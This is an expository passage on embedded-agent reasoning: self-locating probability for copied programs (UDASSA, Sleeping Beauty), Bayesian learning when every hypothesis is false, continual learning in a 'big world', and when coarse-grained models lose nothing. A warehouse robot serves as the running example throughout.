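The scheme doesn't specify how copying affects the probabilities. A new copy adds a term to the sum, and $\xi$ determines how much probability that copy receives. If $\xi$ is uniform over running programs, a program on a large computer gets the same probability as one on a small computer.

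### Weighting locations by program length

The programmer Wei Dai proposed a rule called UDASSA that derives the missing probabilities from Solomonoff's prior. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* explains that the name combines "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". The rule assigns each momentary experience the combined prior weight of all programs that output it. Finney suspects that for observers like us, most of this weight comes from two-part programs like Xia's, which generate a universe and then use a bridge to find the observer in it.

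Suppose it takes 20 bits to pick out Dr. Evil's moon base in a description of the universe and 23 bits to pick out the replica. The universe part is the same for both, so it cancels, and the odds are

$$\frac{2^{-20}}{2^{-23}} = 2^{3} = 8$$

Dr. Evil should therefore be 8/9 sure that he is the original. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, UDASSA gives heads a probability of 1/3 if all three wakings take the same number of bits to locate. If the Tuesday waking takes three more bits than the others, the weights are 1, 1 and 1/8, and the probability of heads is 8/17, or about 0.47.

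Paul Christiano arrived at the same idea independently. His *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* notes that it works even in an infinite universe. Nobody can spread probability evenly over infinitely many copies, but weights that shrink with program length can have a finite sum.

Exact copies count under UDASSA, so running a second simulation of a brain generally doubles the weight of its experiences. The size of the computer can matter too. Suppose a simulation runs on a computer two atoms thick, and one 21-bit program finds it through the first layer while another finds it through the second. Together the two programs give the simulation a weight of $2 \times 2^{-21} = 2^{-20}$. Splitting the computer into two layers that run separately gives two simulations with weight $2^{-21}$ each, so the total stays the same. A simulation on a computer built with only one layer would have half that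 weight.

Christiano welcomes this dependence on hardware because he found his earlier way of counting simulations inconsistent. Oddly, though, moving a simulated person from the thick computer to a thin one would reduce their weight as much as tossing a coin to decide whether to shut the simulation down. The result also depends on how the locating program works. A program that finds the computer once and then tracks it over time doesn't have to specify a layer, so thickness might make little difference.

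The result also depends on the description language, as it does with Cai's hypotheses. Four extra bits for the moon base would reverse Dr. Evil's odds, and Christiano says he has no idea how to choose the right language. A commenter on the post adds that in a universe containing nearly every possible pattern, pointing to one observer may take as many bits as describing that observer directly. Dai later gave up UDASSA for updateless decision theory.

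### Deciding what counts as a copy

All these rules need a list of the places where the reasoner might be. Oesterheld argues in *Naturalized induction: a challenge for evidential and causal decision theory* that an agent can't even choose an action without such a list. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, while causal decision theory considers only what the action would bring about.

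In Oesterheld's first problem, two similar agents with the same goals are in separate rooms, each with a button. Agent 1's button creates 1 unit of value and agent 2's destroys 50. You know that agent 1 is you. Suppose there is a 1/2 probability that agent 2 is also you. Under causal decision theory, pressing then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = −24.5, so you shouldn't press. If agent 2 isn't you, pressing is worth 1, so you should. An evidential agent refuses in both cases if the two agents' choices are strongly enough correlated, because pressing is evidence that the other agent presses too.

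The second problem puts the agents in two different possible worlds. Now what evidential decision theory recommends also depends on the list. If the agent in world 2 isn't you, your existence shows that world 2 isn't real, and you can press safely. If it might be you, and the worlds are equally likely, pressing is worth −24.5 again.

Oesterheld doubts that there is an objective fact about which physical processes run a given algorithm, because no test could settle it. Matching outputs isn't enough to show that two processes run the same algorithm, since two sorting programs can give identical results on every input while working in different ways. For the warehouse robot, a cabinet running identical code is an easy case, but one running last month's version is not.

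In his workaround, the agent pretends to be an imaginary extra entity that exists in every possible world, and chooses according to how its decision correlates with what real agents do. The agent then never needs a list. But it refuses to press the button in the second problem even when world 2 obviously contains no copy of it. Causal decision theory can't use the method, because an imaginary entity causes nothing.

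### One program, many runs

These cases are ordinary for software, because an operator can run a program on ten machines, pause it, restore it from a saved state, or copy it halfway through a task.

If ten cabinets run the robot's program on the same data, Elga's rule gives each location 1/10. Suppose taking the left aisle earns 5 points in nine of the warehouses and loses 20 in the other. Going left is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 points on average. Some writers avoid asking which instance the robot is. Wolpert considers the question meaningless for identical instances, and Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* recommends thinking of oneself as all of one's copies at once. A robot that did this would add up the results in all ten warehouses and get 25 points, which leads to the same choice.

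Pausing the robot does not create a second copy of any state. When the robot resumes, it may not know whether an hour or a week has passed, but these are different possible worlds, and it can estimate the probability of each in the usual way, using what it knows about its operators' habits.

A memory reset recreates the Sleeping Beauty problem without the drug. Elga specifies that the drug returns Beauty's beliefs to what they were before she slept, and restoring a robot's saved memory does the same. Suppose a technician flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the technician runs a test once. If it lands tails, the technician runs the test, restores the robot's memory from before the test, and repeats the test. During the test, a robot that knows this plan should assign heads a probability of 1/3 if the thirders are right, and 1/2 if the halfers are.

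Branching adds a question about continuity. A technician copies the robot's program to a second cabinet, and an hour later copies that copy to a third, while all the instances keep receiving the same data. After the first copying, the robot gives probability 1/2 to being the original. After the second, Elga's rule gives 1/3 because there are three instances. If the robot instead reasons that nothing has happened to the original since it last considered the question, it will keep that probability at 1/2 and divide the rest between the two copies. UDASSA can assign a weight to each of the three instances at that moment, but it has no rule for which later experience continues an earlier one, so the robot can't use it before the copying begins to work out what to expect.

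## Learning when every hypothesis is false

The rules for self-location spread probability over places within possible worlds, so they assume that the real world is one of those worlds. This condition, called realizability, requires the reasoner's prior to assign nonzero probability to the process that generates the data. Game theorists say that such a prior has a grain of truth. Solomonoff induction meets the condition whenever the data come from a computable source.

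A reasoner inside its world can rarely satisfy realizability, the assumption that one of its hypotheses is true. Running a step-by-step model of the warehouse would exceed the robot's time limit, and a model with a simpler stand-in for the cabinet would be at least slightly false. When agents predict one another, assuming realizability can even lead to a contradiction. For example, two players of rock-paper-scissors can't both predict each other better than chance and play to win. Reflective oracles restore realizability for such agents, but only by assuming unlimited computing power.

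Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its hypotheses matches the source of the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, considers this a bigger problem than a badly chosen prior. The prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate, but more data generally don't repair a wrong model.

### What a mixture still guarantees

One guarantee needs no true hypothesis. Let $P_1, P_2, \ldots$ be the robot's hypotheses, with prior weights $w_1, w_2, \ldots$, and let $P_{\text{mix}}$ be their weighted average, which supplies the robot's forecasts. For any hypothesis $k$ and any sequence of data $x$,

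$$P_{\text{mix}}(x) = \sum_i w_i P_i(x) \;\ge\; w_k P_k(x)$$

$$-\ln P_{\text{mix}}(x) \;\le\; -\ln P_k(x) + \ln(1/w_k)$$

The first line holds because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. The second follows from taking logarithms and reversing the signs. Since $-\ln P(x)$ is the total log loss over the sequence, the mixture's loss exceeds that of its best hypothesis by at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is that hypothesis's prior weight. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the difference is at most about 6.9, even over a million observations.

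The derivation doesn't depend on where the data came from, so Demski and Garrabrant object to the common remark that AIXI assumes a computable world. AIXI's forecasts are competitive with those of every computable predictor, whether or not the world is computable.

But the bound is relative to the best hypothesis, so if that hypothesis forecasts badly, the mixture may too. Demski and Garrabrant list what can go wrong without realizability. The posterior can oscillate forever. Events that the reasoner calls 90% likely may happen half the time. Estimates of averages and hidden quantities can be far off, and the reasoner may misidentify causes. A mixture can sometimes still learn a rule that governs only selected bits of its data, but the log-loss bound alone doesn't establish this.

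The bound doesn't guarantee good actions either. It counts only predictions of percepts the agent receives, so a robot that never enters the right aisle isn't penalized for being wrong about it. The optimality results that Demski and Garrabrant cite for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the environment is drawn at random from its own prior, which is true almost by definition. A variant that picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, then acts as if that environment were real, eventually comes close to optimal behavior. But the proof covers only environments that a program with access to random bits could generate.

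### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose the robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. The coin is fair, so both are wrong by the same amount. Each head multiplies the odds for the 60% hypothesis by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The log odds therefore move up or down by 0.405 with every toss.

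After 100 tosses, the typical gap between heads and tails is 10, for example 55 heads and 45 tails. This gap gives odds of $1.5^{10}$, or 57.7 to 1 (log odds of about 4), in favor of one of two equally wrong hypotheses. A gap at least this large occurs in about 37% of runs.

If heads are ahead by 10, the robot assigns a probability of 0.597 to heads on the next toss. It would accept a bet that wins 1 point on heads and loses 1.2 on tails, expecting to gain an average of 0.11 points per bet when it actually loses an average of 0.10.

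More tosses make the robot more confident without making it more accurate. After 10,000 tosses, the typical odds are about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1. The gap between heads and tails keeps returning to zero, so the robot will eventually become just as sure of the other hypothesis, and later switch back. The log-loss bound holds throughout. With 55 heads in 100 tosses, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the 60% hypothesis by 0.68, which is within the bound of $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

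### Where the posterior settles

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows more generally that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on a set of hypotheses that Berk calls the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the truth if the model is correct, but it can contain several hypotheses if the model is wrong, and the probabilities the posterior assigns to them may never settle. In the coin example, both hypotheses belong to the carrier, and the robot's confidence keeps shifting between them.

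The hypotheses in the carrier are those closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra log loss per observation from using hypothesis $\theta$ in place of the true distribution $P^*$:

$$D(P^* \,\|\, P_\theta) = E_{P^*}\!\left[\ln \frac{P^*(x)}{P_\theta(x)}\right]$$

For each coin hypothesis it is 0.020. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended this kind of result to models with infinitely many parameters, under conditions on the model's size and on how much prior probability lies near the closest hypotheses.

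A posterior can converge on the true value and still be too narrow. Suppose the robot estimates its average delivery time and assumes that individual delivery times have a standard deviation of one minute, when the real figure is three. Its estimate will converge on the true average, but its "95%" intervals will be a third as wide as they should be and will contain the true average only about 49% of the time, however many deliveries it records.

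A wrong model can also slow learning. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a reasoner with only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time. If the true rate is 80%, the chance that 50 tosses fail to favor the 80% hypothesis is less than 1 in 10,000. If the true rate is 60%, the 80% hypothesis is still the better one, but that chance rises to about 1 in 10.

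### When Bayes picks the wrong model

A reasoner with only two hypotheses recovers from such setbacks, but with many, some bad hypothesis may always be ahead by luck. Statisticians call a method inconsistent if it doesn't converge on the best available answer no matter how much data it gets. Grünwald and van Ommen looked for this failure in linear regression, one of the most common tools in statistics.

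The learner had to predict a number $Y$ from up to 50 inputs. The true average of $Y$ was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs. The learner averaged over models that used different numbers of inputs, including one that used the correct four. All the models assumed that the noise in $Y$ had the same variance everywhere, which was their only false assumption. A fair coin flip determined whether each data point was ordinary, with noise of variance 1/20, or "easy", with every input and $Y$ exactly zero.

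Although the easy points lie exactly on the right line, over 30 runs the learner gave most of its probability to models with far too many inputs. Up to about 100 data points, its squared error was roughly three times that of the best model. The learner was also overconfident about its accuracy. When Grünwald and van Ommen allowed 100 inputs, the learner took longer to recover. When they gave every point the same level of noise, it did very well with either number of inputs.

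Grünwald and van Ommen infer from this trend that a learner with infinitely many possible inputs would never recover. The experiments can't show that directly, though Grünwald and John Langford had proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem. Grünwald and van Ommen call their set-up "evilly chosen" and say further study is needed to determine whether real data cause the same trouble. The effect was weaker when the easy points varied slightly around zero.

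The failure is consistent with the log-loss bound. The learner's mixture of complicated models made very narrow forecasts at the easy points and gained more there than it lost elsewhere, so its total log loss was lower than the best single model's. A single model in this class with low log loss also has low squared error, but a mixture with low log loss can have high squared error. After about 90 data points, the mixture's lead over the best single model was so large that the learner's own prior gave it a probability below $e^{-30}$. A reasoner can use such a surprise as evidence that all its hypotheses are wrong.

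Their repair, SafeBayes, weakens the effect of the data by raising each likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_\eta(H \mid x) \;\propto\; P(x \mid H)^{\eta}\, P(H)$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ gives ordinary updating, and $\eta = 0$ ignores the data. To choose $\eta$, SafeBayes tries a range of values, here from 1 down to 1/256, and goes through the data in order for each one. At each point it calculates the expected log loss on the next observation of a single hypothesis drawn from the weakened posterior. It then selects the $\eta$ with the lowest total loss. It scores single hypotheses because scoring the mixture favors values near 1, which does not fix the problem.

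SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary updating when the regression model was correct, but far better when the model was wrong. It needed about twice as much data with the wrong model as with the correct one, as expected when half the points carry little information.

### When actions produce the evidence

The regression learner had no influence over its data. An agent does, and this can keep a false model in place. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe the points at which such an agent can come to rest. Let $\sigma(a)$ be how often the agent takes action $a$, $Q(y \mid a)$ the true probability of consequence $y$, and $Q_\theta(y \mid a)$ its probability under hypothesis $\theta$. The misfit of the hypothesis is

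$$K(\sigma, \theta) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\, E_Q\!\left[\ln \frac{Q(y \mid a)}{Q_\theta(y \mid a)}\right]$$

A Berk–Nash equilibrium consists of a policy and a belief. The policy takes only actions that are best according to the belief, and the belief gives probability only to hypotheses with the lowest misfit under that policy. Misfit gives no weight to actions the agent never takes, so the belief can be badly wrong about them. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game of the finite kind they study has an equilibrium, and that if the behavior of agents who update by Bayes's rule settles down, it settles at an equilibrium.

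Their main example is a seller who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are really 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. The seller believes that average sales are $a - b \times \text{price}$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. The true values, 42 and 4, lie outside these ranges.

| The seller's policy | Best-fitting belief | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 |
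|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge 10 | Any with $a - 10b = 2$ | 54 to 60 | 20 |
| Always charge 2 | $a = 40$, $b = 3$ | 68 | 100 |
| Charge 2 in 35 of every 36 periods | $a = 40$, $b = 10/3$ | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A seller who always charges 2 or always charges 10 comes to believe that the other price would be better. Only the mixed policy in the last row is an equilibrium. The seller keeps returning to a price that earns 20, and more data never corrects the belief that this price earns 66.7 on average.

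Another of their examples comes from psychology. An instructor praises or criticizes students after a test, and neither affects how they do on the next test. A student who does badly by chance will usually do better next time. If the instructor criticizes every below-average result, the criticized students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average and the praised ones decline by the same amount. An instructor who doesn't allow for this concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, and starts to criticize some good results too. If the instructor hardly minds giving insincere criticism, the equilibrium is to criticize nearly everyone.

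An embedded agent is especially likely to fall into this trap because its model tends to leave out parts of the agent. Suppose the warehouse robot thinks aisle three is difficult, so it plans longer before entering. The planning heats the processor, which slows the arm, and the crates arrive late. If the robot's model doesn't include heat, the robot will take the delay as confirmation that the aisle is difficult.

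### Three responses and their costs

The most direct response is to enlarge the hypothesis class. If the robot adds a fair-coin hypothesis to its existing two, the odds in favor of the fair coin after 1,000 tosses are typically about a million to one. Enlarging the class is worth doing when the robot or its designers can identify what is missing and have the resources to include it, as with the heat in aisle three.

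A larger class doesn't always help, though. In the regression experiment, extra inputs delayed recovery because they didn't address the false assumption about noise. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that to learn as fast as it would under a correct model, a reasoner generally needs a class that contains every mixture of its members. For ordinary regression, this would mean allowing noise made up of any number of bell curves, which they consider impractical. An embedded reasoner also can't enlarge its class enough to cover a world that contains the reasoner.

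Tempered updating, which is any method that uses a power $\eta$ below 1, takes much less computation. In the delivery example, $\eta = 1/9$ gives intervals of the correct width. Jewson describes several ways to choose the power, such as adjusting it until intervals contain the right answer as often as they should in repeated samples. But one power generally can't correct the uncertainty about every quantity at once.

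Tempering doesn't supply a missing hypothesis either. With $\eta = 0.1$, the typical odds after 100 coin tosses are 1.5 to 1 instead of 57.7 to 1, but after 10,000 tosses they reach 57.7 to 1. A tempered reasoner also learns more slowly when its model is right. The probability it gives to two days' outcomes together generally differs from the product of its forecast for the first day and its forecast for the second after updating on the first, which is awkward for an agent that plans ahead. Tempering makes most sense when the best hypothesis is good enough for the task and the main danger is overconfidence.

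A reasoner can also use sets of distributions as hypotheses. One such hypothesis might specify that the dock door alternates and leave the truck traffic outside unspecified. It includes every distribution in which the door alternates, so the real world can satisfy it even if the robot could never describe the traffic. Statisticians use a related idea to test how far a conclusion depends on a model $P$. They check how much the conclusion varies across all distributions of the form $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$, where $Q$ can be any distribution. Jewson notes that such formal analyses are rare. Infra-Bayesian physicalism builds a theory of agents on hypotheses that are sets.

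To act on a set, an agent needs a further rule, and a common choice is to maximize the worst-case average. Suppose the robot assumes only that the chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. It rejects a bet that wins 1 and loses 1.2, because the worst-case average is a loss of 0.32. But it also rejects a bet that wins 1.2 and loses 1, which would earn 0.10 on average, because the worst-case average is a loss of 0.12. This caution makes sense when a mistake could be irreversible and the robot knows which parts of its model it can't trust. For everyday choices between aisles, it would make the robot turn down too many good options.

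### Agents that never stop learning

Some reinforcement learning research assumes that the agent will always be too small for its world, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call the big world hypothesis. The Canadian research institute Amii (2023) summarizes a talk in which Javed described an agent that can't represent the best policy because the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two conclude that an agent has to update its approximations continuously.

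Suppose the dock door is open on 75% of mornings in summer and 25% in winter, and the robot has no calendar and can store only one number. The best fixed forecast is 0.5, which gives an average log loss of 0.69. A robot that keeps adjusting its forecast to recent mornings can bring the loss close to 0.56. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) accordingly judges an agent by its average error over time, under a limit on how much information the agent can hold.

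*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives the limit on the agent's capacity from embeddedness instead of imposing it. The world is modeled as a computation that can run any program, and each location in it depends only on its neighbors. Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, is an example. The agent is a finite region of this world, so it always has less capacity than its surroundings.

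An agent can be given a goal called interactivity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given the agent's past. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behavior is complex but predictable from its past. An agent's capacity provably limits its interactivity. Since these program lengths can't be computed in general, the working version compares two predictors, one that stops learning now and one that continues, and rewards the agent for the difference in their errors. An agent that stops learning is suboptimal under this reward.

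In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions. A deep network without nonlinear steps sustained its interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave, which a predictor could follow only by continuing to learn. Adding layers raised its interactivity considerably, and widening them raised it slightly. A network with ReLU units, the standard nonlinear kind, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable pattern.

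The theorem about stopping depends heavily on the chosen goal. If the predictor stops learning, the two errors are identical and the score is zero by definition. But an agent rewarded for delivering crates might do well with a fixed policy in a warehouse that seldom changes. Lewandowski and colleagues call the link between interactivity and adaptability speculative. The experiments give better evidence for a narrower claim, that some standard networks lose the ability to keep learning even when they only have to predict their own behavior.

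## Reasoning at several levels of detail

A reasoner that is small compared with its world has to describe most of that world coarsely. For example, a gas of 40 molecules, each in one of two connected chambers, has $2^{40}$ possible arrangements, and a reasoner that tracks every molecule needs a probability for each arrangement. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, calculates that a supercomputer performing $10^{18}$ operations per second would take about fourteen days to update these probabilities once, and about forty thousand years for 50 molecules. A reasoner that tracks only the number of molecules in the left chamber needs 41 probabilities, which the same computer can update in a few quadrillionths of a second.

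For the same reason, the warehouse robot thinks about crates, shelves and people, not atoms. But it can't ignore the finer levels altogether, because a hairline crack in a wheel can stop a delivery. Its own mind also appears at two levels, as beliefs and plans and as electric charges in memory cells. Bridge hypotheses connect these levels, but the robot also needs to know when it can safely reason at one level alone.

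### What several models of one world require

Demski and Garrabrant imagine a reasoner with several models of the same world, some more accurate than others. Its processing power is limited, so it has to use the less accurate ones most of the time. This creates three tasks, and the two researchers think standard probability theory gives little guidance on them.

- *Moving between levels.* The robot plans its route with a map of the aisles. If a wheel starts to slip, it has to decide whether to switch to a model of friction and tyre wear.
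- *Keeping the levels consistent.* The models don't line up perfectly, so the robot has to translate between them. "The aisle is blocked" has to correspond to some set of positions of crates.
- *Revising one level when another changes.* A contradiction between two models may be harmless, since coarse models are only approximations. It may also reveal a serious mistake in either model.

Revision is hardest when it affects the robot's goals. Demski and Garrabrant observe that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models. A robot that wants to deliver crates can therefore keep that goal when physicists revise their theory of matter. Demski and Garrabrant leave open what should happen when the high-level model itself changes. If the warehouse replaced its crates with pipes and loose grain, it would be unclear what the robot's goal meant.

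### When a coarse description loses nothing

A Markov chain is a system in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. Suppose a register in the robot's processor stores a choice of aisle, left or right, and the processor is either cool or warm. Each minute, the stored choice changes with probability 0.1 as new orders arrive, and the temperature changes with probability 0.3. The two never change in the same minute.

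| Now | Next: left, cool | Next: left, warm | Next: right, cool | Next: right, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, cool | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Left, warm | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Right, cool | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Right, warm | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

We can now merge the four states into two, "left" and "right". From either of the "left" states, the chance of staying on the left is 0.9, and the same holds on the right. The merged system is therefore also a Markov chain, and knowing the temperature wouldn't improve any forecast of the stored choice.

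The general condition compares every two fine states $s$ and $s'$ that belong to the same group. They must have the same total probability of moving into each group $B$:

$$\sum_{t \in B} P(t \mid s) = \sum_{t \in B} P(t \mid s')$$

Mathematicians call this condition strong lumpability. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, use a broader condition, informational closure, which also covers systems with longer memories:

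$$I(\text{fine past};\ \text{coarse future}) = I(\text{coarse past};\ \text{coarse future})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The condition holds when the fine history reveals no more about the coarse future than the coarse history does.

Symmetry is one reason such levels exist. Exchanging "cool" and "warm" everywhere in the table leaves every number the same, and Rosas proves that merging the states connected by such an exchange never loses anything. In one experiment, a network of 400 simulated neurons stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Descriptions that ignored rotations or reflections predicted their own values 250 steps later much better than arbitrary descriptions of the same size.

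Even at a closed level, beliefs that take little computation may not be the best ones. Suppose the reasoner watching the gas gets a noisy reading of each molecule's position. It can add up the readings and use the total to update only its beliefs about the count, but the total doesn't preserve which molecule gave which reading. A reasoner that updated all $2^{40}$ probabilities and then worked out the count would have a better estimate, but this would take fourteen days.

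### One faulty transition

Suppose a connection in the processor weakens. When the processor is warm and the stored choice is "left", the choice now flips to "right" half the time. The second row of the table becomes 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0.5, and the other rows stay the same. The chance of leaving "left" is now 0.1 when the processor is cool and 0.5 when it is warm, so the merger fails.

Over a long run, the four states take up 3, 2, 6 and 7 of every 18 minutes. The best single forecast for leaving "left" is therefore (3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5)/5 = 0.26. It is correct on average, but too high for a cool processor and too low for a warm one. The cost in bits is the extra uncertainty about the next merged state $Z_{t+1}$ when the robot knows only the present merged state $Z_t$ and not the fine state $X_t$:

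$$H(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t) - H(Z_{t+1} \mid X_t) = \frac{5\,h(0.26) - 3\,h(0.1) - 2\,h(0.5)}{18} \approx 0.040$$

where $h(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability $p$. For the sound processor the difference is exactly zero.

The merged system is also no longer a Markov chain. In the minute after the choice becomes "left", it flips back about 32% of the time. If it doesn't flip then, the chance that it flips in the next minute is 24%, because the processor is more likely to be cool. The robot could recover part of the loss by remembering how long the choice has stayed the same, but its description would then need more than two states. No other way of merging the states is exact either. The two "right" states now differ too, since a processor that is warm while the choice is "right" may still be warm when the choice returns to "left".

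If the robot doesn't notice the fault and keeps its old two-state model, it will expect "left" half the time, when the true figure is 28%. Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, limit how fast such errors can grow. Let $e_k$ be the list of errors in the fine states' probabilities after $k$ steps, and let $\lVert e_k \rVert_1$ be the sum of their sizes. Then

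$$\lVert e_k \rVert_1 \le \lVert e_0 \rVert_1 + k\,\lVert \Pi A - AP \rVert_\infty$$

$P$ is the fine table of transitions, $\Pi$ is the merged one, and $A$ divides each merged state's probability among its fine states, here half to cool and half to warm. The last factor is the largest error that one step can add, which is 0 for the sound processor and 0.4 for the faulty one. The sum can never exceed 2, so for this fault the bound is useless after five minutes. If the fault had shifted a probability of only 0.001, a hundred minutes would add at most 0.1. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) describes chains whose errors exactly reach a bound of this kind, so no better bound is possible without further assumptions.

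### Levels that behave like software

When a computer runs the instruction `c = a + b`, the new value of `c` depends on the values of `a` and `b`, but not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. Rosas and colleagues look for levels of this kind in natural systems as well as computers. They define two further kinds of closure:

- A level has causal closure if every difference in the fine history that matters for the coarse future is visible at the coarse level. Someone who sets the coarse state then has as much control over the coarse future as someone who sets every fine detail.
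- Computational closure concerns the smallest model that predicts each level from its own past, where histories with the same forecasts again count as one state. A level has it if merging states of the fine model produces the coarse model.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, and that either implies computational closure if the present fine state determines the coarse state. At a causally closed level, a reasoner can therefore predict and simulate the coarse process exactly, using a simplified version of the fine theory.

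Computational closure alone guarantees much less. In one of their examples, a chain has four states, with 1 and 2 merged into A and 3 and 4 merged into B. States 1 and 3 always lead to A, and states 2 and 4 always lead to B. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the record of As and Bs is statistically identical to a series of fair coin tosses. The smallest model of a fair coin has a single state, which is trivially a merger of the fine model's states, so the level is computationally closed. But anyone who sees the fine state knows the next letter for certain, so the merger loses a full bit at every step. No study of the As and Bs alone could reveal this loss. A robot whose coarse model seems to leave only random noise unexplained may therefore be missing a pattern that would let it predict that noise perfectly from the finer states.

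The theory has limits even where closure holds. Its guarantees are causal only if the fine description leaves out nothing relevant; otherwise they are only about prediction. Pure noise can also satisfy causal closure, so closure doesn't show that a level computes anything interesting. The predictive models can be too large to estimate from data in practice. The review *Emergence* (2025) also finds it unclear how these closures relate to novelty, another way of defining emergence. That objection matters more to a philosopher of science than to the robot, which needs levels that predict well whether or not they are novel.

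### Getting interventions right

Informational closure averages over histories that actually occur, but a planner also needs forecasts for actions it has never taken. Causal abstraction addresses this need directly. A causal model consists of variables, rules for how they affect one another, and an account of what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. A coarse causal model is an abstraction of a fine one if, for every permitted intervention $i$,

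$$\tau(\text{fine outcome of } i) = \text{coarse outcome of } \omega(i)$$

where $\tau$ translates states to the coarse level and $\omega$ translates interventions. Intervening in detail and then summarizing must give the same result as summarizing and then intervening. When the models involve chance, the two sides are probability distributions.

Suppose a technician sets the stored choice to "left". In the working processor, the choice flips during the next minute with probability 0.1 at any temperature, so the intervention has a definite effect at the coarse level. In the faulty one, the probability is 0.1 or 0.5 depending on the temperature, so a model that contains only the aisle can't be right in both cases. That model is still a valid abstraction if the interventions are limited to a cool processor and it has to forecast only the next minute. The guarantee therefore covers a stated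 list of interventions and a stated set of outcomes, and a robot that plans something outside them has to check the finer model.

### Concepts that survive translation

Two models can make the same predictions but divide the world up differently. The robot might explain its behavior in terms of choices and the technician in terms of voltages. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one reasoner can be sure of computing its concept from whatever concept another reasoner uses. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. They call it natural over two parts of the world if it meets two conditions:

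- *Mediation.* Once the latent is known, neither part gives any further information about the other.
- *Redundancy.* Each part alone is enough to determine the latent.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Two separate regions of the gas are nearly independent given the temperature, and measuring either region reveals the temperature.

The guarantee assumes that the reasoners make the same predictions about both parts, and that the other reasoner's latent also satisfies mediation. The other reasoner's latent must then contain any information the parts share. Each part determines a natural latent, so a natural latent consists entirely of shared information, and the other reasoner's latent determines it too. The conditions are also necessary, because the other reasoner could use one of the two parts as its latent, and translation would then be possible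 only if that part alone determined the first reasoner's concept.

The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it 1,000 more times. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing one batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then guarantees that someone who models the coin by its bias can infer Carol's majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

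This helps with revision, because if the robot's old physics correctly predicted two parts of the warehouse, a natural latent over those parts will still be definable in any new physics that explains how they are connected. But many pairs of things don't have even an approximate natural latent. And the theorem shows only that a translation exists, so two reasoners still have to find out which of their words refer to the same latent.

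### When the robot may call itself a program

The robot can model itself as a program that reads its data and chooses an aisle if it meets the lumpability condition, which requires that all physical states that count as the same program state give the same probabilities for the next program state. Engineers design computers to come close to meeting this condition. A range of voltages counts as a 1, and error-correcting memory stores extra bits so that it can repair a single flipped bit. A technician can replace a chip with one from another manufacturer without changing any of the robot's choices.

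The installed program is also a plausible natural latent between the cabinet's behavior on Monday and on Tuesday. Wentworth and Lorell expect an approximate natural latent wherever one component of a system persists while the rest is thoroughly scrambled. The program persists from day to day, while the exact voltages change millions of times a second.

These reasons apply only under normal operating conditions. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026), which is about when a physical system computes by itself and not just in an observer's interpretation, notes that computers work only within certain ranges of temperature, voltage and noise, so a claim that a device computes has to specify those ranges. The paper's criterion doesn't provide a procedure for finding the right level of description either.

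A failing memory chip takes the robot outside the range where the program-level description works. A stored 4 becomes a 6 although no instruction changed it, and that description contains no cause for the change. To explain it, the robot has to reason about memory cells and temperatures. With the faulty processor described earlier, the robot would need, on average, about four hours of stored choices to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of a two-state model with the corrected figure of 0.26 over the old one. It would then know that something was wrong, but not what. If it also logged its temperature, it would reach the same odds in favor of the true four-state model in about two hours and could identify heat as the problem. The robot could then add temperature to its self-description, or have the part replaced and go back to thinking of itself as a program.

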